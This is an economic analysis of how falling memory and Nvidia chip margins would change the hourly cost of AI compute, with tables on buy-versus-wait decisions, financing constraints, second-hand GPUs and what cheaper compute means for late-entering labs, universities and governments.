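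The processors' memory has become expensive. The investment bank UBS estimates that a Rubin GPU costs $9,247 to make, including its HBM, and that a Vera processor costs $20,059, all but $704 of which is for memory (中华网, *英伟达Kyber机柜显露真容 内存总量飙升至340.4TB 造价或高达4160万美元*, 2026). Each Vera serves two GPUs, so its memory costs more than the two GPUs combined. Flash storage prices also rose 11.3-fold between April 2023 and May 2026, according to 卜.

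If HBM alone halved in price, and the customer got exactly that saving, the rack would cost 6% less. If server DRAM and storage also halved in price, it would cost 17% less.

These shares are rough because analysts disagree about the price of HBM. Bernstein put HBM4 at $16.60 per gigabyte in June and expected about $53 by 2027, while Cantor's contacts put it at $32. 中华网's article lists $19.76 for HBM4E, a more advanced version. If HBM does reach $53, a later fall to $32 would undo only part of the increase.

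Even if memory prices halved, the memory makers' margins would still be above normal. With costs unchanged, SK hynix's operating margin would fall from 80% to 60%, which is higher than its 2018 peak. Prices would have to fall by 75% in total to bring the margin down to 20%, a plausible average over a whole cycle. Many buyers have contracts with price floors, so they probably wouldn't get the full reduction before 2030.

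### From purchase price to hourly cost

To compare these savings with GPU rents, the cost of the equipment has to be spread over the hours it works. The owner must recover the purchase price and pay interest on the money it has tied up. For equipment that lasts *n* years at an interest rate of *r*, the share of the purchase price to recover each year is

*a* = *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

At 10% interest over five years, *a* is 0.264, so equipment that costs $100 to buy costs $26.40 a year. Without interest it would cost $20. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. With those values, the cost of one GPU-hour is

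(0.24 × *S* + 0.13 × *B* + *R*) / (8,760 × *N* × *u*)

where *S* is the cost of the racks, *B* is the cost of the site, *R* is the yearly running cost, *N* is the number of GPUs and *u* is the share of hours in which they are in use.

Bernstein estimates that the racks, which hold about 256,000 GPUs, would cost $32.3 billion and the site $15.0 billion. Running costs are less certain. At Epoch AI's electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and an average load of 71%, power would cost about $0.5 billion a year. Bernstein gets $1.3 billion because it assumes 15 cents and a full load. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that power, maintenance and other running costs total about $0.2 million a year per rack, or $0.7 billion for 3,557 racks. Their estimate is for an older rack that uses less power, so $0.9 billion a year seems reasonable for Vera Rubin.

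If the GPUs are in use 90% of the time, an hour costs $5.25, fairly close to the $4.92 that Nishball and colleagues estimated for a Vera Rubin chip.

Some of the assumptions matter as much as the margins do:

- **Use.** If the GPUs were busy 70% of the time instead of 90%, an hour would cost $6.75, or 29% more.
- **Interest.** For hardware that lasts five years, an increase in the interest rate from 6% to 12% adds 17% to its yearly cost.
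- **Lifetime.** Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site with GB200 chips at $8.5 billion. This rises to $13 billion if the hardware lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.
- **Electricity.** If the price of power doubled, an hour would cost only about 5% more.

How long a chip stays in use also depends partly on margins. If new chips suddenly became a third cheaper, customers would pay less to rent old ones, and some owners might retire them early. A cloud company that expects chip prices to drop therefore has to earn back what it paid for its chips faster, which raises the cost of compute until the drop comes.

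### What each change would save

The table applies the hourly formula to several cases. In the "Memory margins fall" case, all memory and storage prices drop by 75%. Nvidia's direct costs are 25% of its $23.0 billion of sales per site, or $5.75 billion. UBS's figures, with HBM at $16.60 per gigabyte, suggest memory makes up about three quarters of the production cost of the processors in a rack. Nvidia also sells switches, so the table assumes memory makes up 70% of its direct costs overall.

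| Case | Site cost per gigawatt | Cost per GPU-hour | Saving per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | $47.3 billion | $5.25 | |
| Nvidia's margin falls to 62% | $39.4 billion | $4.32 | 18% |
| Memory margins fall, Nvidia keeps its dollar profit | $40.9 billion | $4.48 | 15% |
| Memory margins fall, Nvidia keeps its 75% margin | $31.9 billion | $3.41 | 35% |
| Memory margins fall and Nvidia's falls to 62% | $28.1 billion | $2.97 | 43% |
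| Glut | $24.2 billion | $2.51 | 52% |

Cheaper memory would cut the cost of compute by 15% to 35%, depending only on how Nvidia sets its prices. When Nvidia's costs rose, it raised its prices by $2.27 for every extra dollar of cost. If it cut prices at the same rate when costs fell, an hour of compute would cost $4.03, a saving of 23%.

If Nvidia kept its dollar profit, its gross margin would rise from 75% to 86%, even though its customers would be paying less.

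The 43% saving is much less likely than the 18% one. It would cut Nvidia's gross profit per gigawatt from about $17 billion to $4.5 billion, because Nvidia would earn a lower percentage margin on much cheaper parts. Nvidia would accept that only if rivals offered enough competitive chips to force its prices down, not just because memory got cheaper.

The glut case assumes margins as bad as the worst in the last downturn. Memory makers lose 67 cents for every dollar of sales, as SK hynix did in early 2023, and Nvidia's gross margin falls to 43.5%, as it did in mid-2022. Memory would then cost 88% less than now. But an hour of compute would be only 46 cents cheaper than if both margins returned to normal, because most of the remaining cost is buildings, running costs and other rack equipment, which come to $1.97 an hour in every case.

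A glut would also leave many GPUs idle. If they were in use only 60% of the time, each hour of use would cost the owner $3.76 even with the cheapest hardware in the table. The owner might have to rent them out for much less, because once it has paid for the GPUs, any rent above the running cost of about 45 cents an hour reduces its loss. Renters could therefore save far more than 52% for a while, but few companies would build new data centres at such prices.

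### Compared with technical progress

A fall in margins makes compute cheaper once, whereas chips get better with each generation. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the launch prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 with their maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI. Speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year, even though launch prices rose by 14.8% a year.

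A 34% price cut would give buyers 52% more speed per dollar, about as much as they gain from 15 months of progress at 41% a year. If that cut came from Nvidia's margin falling from 75% to 62% over three years, speed per dollar would grow by about 62% a year during that time, then return to 41%.

Memory per dollar of GPU grew much more slowly, by 9% a year according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, so the same price cut would equal almost five years of progress. Lower margins would therefore help most with work that needs a lot of memory, such as running very large models.

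By Bernstein's figures, a billion dollars spent on a Vera Rubin data centre buys 79% more calculating speed than a billion spent on a Blackwell one. The capital cost of a given amount of computing therefore fell by 44% in one generation, even though the price of a site went up. That is slightly more than the 41% by which the cost of a site would fall if both Nvidia's and the memory makers' margins returned to normal.

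The gain can be larger in practice, because maximum speed leaves out improvements in memory and networking. In early tests on engineering samples, Vera Rubin did five times as much work per dollar as the GB200 when running the DeepSeek R1 model (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*). Nvidia claims larger gains. In July it said that Vera Rubin could produce a million tokens for about a tenth of the GB200's cost (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*), and a month later it claimed a 35-fold reduction compared with Grace Blackwell Ultra (NVIDIA, 2026, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*). These figures depend heavily on the model and on how fast it has to answer, so the outside test is a safer guide. Even a fivefold gain is far more than the 1.8-fold gain from both margins returning to normal.

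The cost of using AI falls faster still, because models and software improve along with the chips. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an 18% saving equals about four weeks of progress and a 43% saving less than three months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of about 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which would make the 43% saving equal to three to four months. Estimates vary widely with the test and the level of performance, and the same paper cites earlier work with rates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

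These rates already include the effects of cheaper hardware and any price cuts by AI companies, so they would capture part of a fall in chip margins. They also apply only to a fixed level of performance. A company that wants last year's quality can wait a few months and save more than it would from any plausible fall in margins. A lab that wants to build the best model can't rely on waiting, because its rivals benefit from the same progress and it still needs more compute than before. For that lab, a 43% fall in the cost of a GPU-hour would mean 77% more GPU-hours for the same budget.

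## What falling margins would mean for late entrants

A late entrant is a company, government or university that acquires large amounts of compute only after the first wave of buyers. If margins fall, it can pay less than those buyers did, but it has to go without the compute until then. Even if margins don't fall, it could pay less for the same compute, because better chips arrive every year.

### Whether to buy now or wait

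Waiting makes sense for a buyer only if they expect the price of a given amount of computing to fall by more than the net value the compute would produce in the meantime. That fall in price includes the benefit of newer chips. Net value is what the compute earns, or what its results are worth to the owner, minus the cost of power, space and staff.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built a computing cluster from second-hand parts, put the price of a new server with eight B200s at $600,000, or $75,000 per GPU. The table compares buying one of these GPUs now with waiting two years. The assumptions are that the GPU is in use 90% of the time, running it costs $1 an hour, capital costs 10% a year, and new chips give 41% more speed per dollar each year, the long-run average that Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

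| | Prices fall by a third in two years | Prices rise 15% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of the same hardware in two years | $50,000 | $99,000 |
| Cost of the same speed, using newer chips | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Saved by waiting, including interest | $66,000 | $41,000 |
| Value per hour above which buying now is better | $5.20 | $3.60 |

In the first case, waiting saves $50,000 on the hardware and about $16,000 in interest. The GPU would have run for about 15,800 hours by then, so the saving is $4.20 an hour, or $5.20 including the running cost. The second case assumes that Nvidia keeps raising its server prices at the 2026 rate, reportedly about 15%. Waiting still saves money on hardware, because chips improve faster than their prices rise.

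In early December 2026, a 24-month B200 contract cost $5.99 an hour. A buyer who could earn that much would therefore do better to buy now in both cases, though only slightly better in the first.

But whatever makes chips cheaper would probably lower rents too. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that rents on some long leases fell 30% to 40% within a few weeks. A fall of that size would cut the $5.99 rent to between $3.60 and $4.20. Waiting would then be clearly better if chip prices were about to fall, and buying would be only slightly better if they were about to rise.

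Late entrants may not be able to buy at the normal price. *AI GPU Financing in 2026*, a guide from the lender USD.AI, describes supply as mostly allocated to big cloud companies that ordered earlier. It gives a wait of 12 to 18 months for large B200 orders, or a premium of $10,000 to $20,000 per GPU on the resale market. With interest, that premium would raise the $5.20 in the table to between $5.90 and $6.70, which would cancel nearly all of the advantage of buying now or make waiting better. The premium may have shrunk since, because Faisal reports that server makers have cut prices and shortened delivery times.

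Waiting until 2026 was expensive for renters. A lab renting 1,000 B200s around the clock for a year would pay $63 million at the actual rent of $7.21 per GPU-hour, compared with $34 million at the $3.91 that the forward curve had implied.

### What late buyers gained from the fibre glut

The telecoms bust after 2001 is the usual example of an advantage from investing late. Global Crossing listed $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. In 2003, Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of the company. In 2011, the American network operator Level 3 agreed to buy Global Crossing for about $3 billion, including its debt. Singapore Technologies Telemedia seems to have done well, although it also had to lend the company money.

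Chips age much faster than fibre. A cable can carry data for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end, but a GPU's owner can't upgrade it that way. If new chips give 41% more speed per dollar each year, a three-year-old chip has to cost 64% less than it did originally to match a new one, before counting its higher power use. After eight years, about as long as the Singapore company held Global Crossing, it has to cost 94% less. A used chip at a third of its original price may therefore be no better value than a new one.

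Land, buildings and power connections are more like fibre. They make up much of the $15.0 billion that remains in Bernstein's cost estimate for a one-gigawatt site after subtracting the racks. Someone who bought a failed data centre cheaply could fill it with new chips, although an old building may need new cooling first.

Early buyers may also be less burdened than the late-advantage argument assumes. At $5.99 an hour, a B200 earns about $79,000 in two years after running costs, which covers its $75,000 purchase price but not all of the interest. By the time a late entrant can buy the same speed for $25,000, the early buyer has almost paid off its chip.

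If rents fall sooner, the early buyer loses money, but the late entrant doesn't necessarily gain customers, because the early buyer will still rent out its chips at any price above their running cost. If the early buyer goes bankrupt, the chips' next owner will have paid even less for them. Cheap capacity is much more helpful to a late entrant that wants to use compute than to one that wants to sell it.

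### How lending favours established companies

Established companies have their own supply contracts and can use their revenue from compute to buy more of it. They can also borrow at lower interest rates. If Nvidia's margin fell to 62%, a newcomer that paid 12% interest instead of 6% would lose more than half of the resulting saving per GPU-hour to the extra interest.

According to SemiAnalysis, lenders lack good tools for pricing the risk of a GPU loan, so they rely on customers with strong credit ratings or on a third party's guarantee. A new lab has neither, which will make it harder for a cloud company to borrow against that lab's contract to build a data centre.

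Newcomers also have to put up more of their own money. In November 2026, a claim circulated that lenders had cut the share of a GPU purchase they finance from 80% to 50%, though its original source is unclear. *GPU Financing for Data Centers*, another USD.AI guide, already gave 50% to 80% as the typical range by June, with repayment over one to three years. The claim may therefore describe lenders moving from the top of that range to the bottom.

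Other reports suggest lenders are getting more cautious. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (1 October 2026) reported that banks and investors valued Nvidia's chips at less than Nvidia did. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* adds that the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates while investors grew more sceptical.

A lender that expects chip prices to fall would lend less. Suppose a GPU costs $100 and the lender provides $80, which the borrower repays evenly over three years. After one year the borrower still owes $53. If chip prices fell by a third that year and new chips improved at their usual rate, the GPU would be worth only about $47, so the lender couldn't recover the full debt by seizing and selling it. With a $50 loan, the borrower would owe $33, which selling the GPU would cover. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *The Second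 Contract* that CoreWeave's lenders assume GPUs lose their value evenly over six years. On that schedule, the GPU would still be worth $83 after one year.

If lenders financed a smaller share of chip purchases, newcomers could lose more buying power than they gained from cheaper chips. A company with $20 million of its own can buy $100 million of chips if lenders finance 80%, but only $40 million if they finance 50%. If chips then got a third cheaper, the $40 million would buy what $60 million buys today, so the company would still end up with 40% fewer chips.

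Nvidia offers newcomers a way around this. *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia guaranteeing small cloud companies' financing in exchange for a share of their future revenue. Such a company would pay Nvidia when it buys a chip and again when it rents the chip out. The second payment wouldn't appear in the chip's price, so the company could save less than a fall in Nvidia's chip margin suggests.

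### Who would buy and who would rent

Late entrants benefit from different margins depending on how they get their compute.

| Late entrant | Likely choice | Whose margins it pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New AI lab | Rent at first, perhaps buy later | Cloud company, chip designer, memory makers |
| Cloud company | Buy | Chip designer, server maker, memory makers |
| Government programme | Buy a shared machine, or pay for rented time | The same as a cloud company, or the same as a lab |
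| University | Rent, or use a government machine | Cloud company, chip designer, memory makers |

A company that rents chips can save a lot even if Nvidia's margin doesn't fall. Between early 2023 and October 2025, H100 rental prices fell 44% while Nvidia's gross margin rose from about 63% to 73%. A cloud company that buys new chips saves only if Nvidia, its suppliers or the memory makers charge less, and it is worse off if rental prices fall first.

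A new AI lab usually rents because it doesn't yet know how much compute it will need, and its bargaining position is weak. When a first rental contract ends, Cape Fear Advisors expect the new rent to be between what the owner would lose by leaving the rack switched off and what it would cost the customer to produce the same compute itself. That upper limit is low for Microsoft, which can build its own data centres, but a lab that can't may have to pay much more.

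Some young companies that run models for customers have started to buy their own chips. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* attributes this to the difficulty of finding enough capacity to rent. These companies stop paying the cloud company's margin, but they bear the loss if prices fall. Other start-ups have rented more capacity than they need. One that earns tens of millions of dollars a month is reselling computing time it had rented, according to Faisal. A lab that can work at irregular times might benefit from renting such leftover capacity between other companies' training runs.

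A **university** whose demand comes in bursts has a good reason to rent. Suppose prices fall and it keeps a B200 busy only 45% of the time. Buying now would beat waiting only if each hour of use were worth more than $9, and the university could rent on demand for $7.21 an hour. The university may not be able to wait, since researchers often have to spend a grant by a fixed date.

A government can borrow cheaply and keep a machine busy by sharing it among many researchers, so buying makes more sense. Britain, for example, funded Isambard-AI, a £225 million computer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. A government unsure where prices are going could buy half of a machine now and the other half two years later. It would miss some of the saving if prices fell, but it could use the first half in the meantime.

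Governments can also subsidise other people's computing. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) cites a programme in Beijing worth 100 million yuan a year, about $14 million. At the American 24-month rate, that amount would rent fewer than 300 B200s for a year. During a shortage, part of a large subsidy would go to suppliers, because customers would have more money to bid for the same chips.

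### Second-hand chips

Prices of old chips have already collapsed. Cao and colleagues paid $215 each for Nvidia V100s, a model from 2018, in May 2024 and $170 in July. By March 2026, the price was $50 to $60, down about three quarters in less than two years, even though the H100 had become almost impossible to rent. The shortage apparently did little to support the prices of chips too old to replace the new ones.

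Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 V100s from used parts, including the processors and circuit boards, and ran it for a year. The cluster cost about $32,000 in 2024 and would have cost $22,000 in March 2026. Each V100 has only 16 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a large model, so they wrote software that gives each GPU one or a few layers of the model. Each GPU passes its result to the next, and the ordinary processors handle these transfers while the GPUs keep calculating. They tested each GPU before use and kept 10% extra in case of failures.

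The published comparison unfairly favors the V100s because it counts only the price of the GPUs for the V100 cluster, but the price of the whole system for the B200s. The middle row below uses the V100 cluster's full price instead. The figures are peak tokens per second per dollar of purchase price, for a small and a large version of LLaMA.

| Hardware | Price counted | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
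| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 V100s | $7,680 (GPUs only) | 29.2 | 0.20 |
| 128 V100s | $22,000 (whole system) | 10.2 | 0.07 |
| 8 B200s | $600,000 (whole system) | 0.84 | 0.06 |

At full price, the V100s are still 12 times as good a purchase for the small model, but hardly better for the large one.

Electricity then makes the V100s a bad choice for the large model. Matching a server of eight B200s would take roughly 3,000 V100s. At 300 watts each and 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, they would use about $660,000 of electricity a year, compared with about $10,000 for the B200 server. That is more than the B200 server costs to buy. Cao and colleagues also estimate that old hardware causes about 4 times the carbon emissions per token of new hardware for the small model and over 40 times for the large one, on an average electricity grid.

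Used A100s, one generation newer than V100s, look more useful for large models. By the same measurements, about 33 of them would match the eight B200s and cost about $190,000, not counting the servers. A university that runs small models could do well with V100s if it has cheap power and someone to maintain them. Neither option would let a new lab train a leading model.

The A100's future price is hard to predict. Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to past prices. It puts the 40-gigabyte version at $1,900 in March 2026 and, if extended, at about $180 by May 2027. The $180 figure seems too low, since CoreWeave has renewed some A100 rentals for three years and the curve accounts for a chip's age but not for demand.

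The supply of second-hand chips is also uncertain, because owners keep old chips while they can rent them out. Cape Fear Advisors note that the loan agreements of the cloud companies CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale forbid them from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Many newer chips may therefore reach the second-hand market only after their owners repay the loans or default on them.

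### Why cheaper compute may not help weaker firms

Qian and colleagues modelled one company that provides an AI model and two competing firms, such as makers of legal assistants, that adapt it with their own data. The firms pay the provider to fine-tune the model (train it further on their data) and to run the result. In their analysis, cheaper compute raises the provider's profits and makes customers better off, but may reduce the two firms' profits.

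For example, suppose two rival firms each earn $100 million, and a firm that fine-tunes when its rival doesn't takes $50 million from the rival. If fine-tuning costs $60 million, neither firm does it. If the cost drops to $30 million, each firm is better off fine-tuning whatever the other does. Both do it, neither gains customers from the other, and both end up with $70 million. Customers get better products, and the provider gets two new orders.

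Qian and colleagues also find that compute subsidies help consumers only when the costs of compute and data preparation are already fairly low. If so, a government might get more from a subsidy after margins fall than during the shortage. But their model has a single provider and no new entrants, so it can't show whether a new AI lab could catch up with the leaders.

Cheaper compute may not help a new lab compete if customers want the best model rather than just a good enough one. Suppose the leader spends $80 billion a year on compute and a newcomer spends $8 billion. If compute gets 43% cheaper, both can buy about 75% more, and the leader still has ten times as much. If customers always choose the best model, the newcomer is no better off.

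Now suppose the compute for a useful model costs $10 billion at today's prices. After the price cut it costs $5.7 billion, so the newcomer can afford it. But so can any other company with $6 billion, and competition between them may leave little profit for anyone. A second-tier lab that is safe today because few others can afford to compete would lose that protection.

Cheaper compute helps small labs more if the leaders don't respond by training larger models. A lab trains a model once and spreads the cost over all its customers. If training costs $1 billion, that is $10 per customer for a lab with 100 million customers and $100 for one with 10 million. If the cost fell by 43%, the gap would shrink from $90 to about $51 per customer. But if the leader spends its saving on a better model, the smaller lab has to spend more too or fall behind.

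Weaker labs may also have less money by the time compute gets cheaper. Faisal cites a Financial Times report that even OpenAI had trouble completing a funding round after lowering its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. If prices fell by a third, $20 billion would buy as much compute as $30 billion does today. A small lab whose funding fell by more than a third could afford less compute than it can now.
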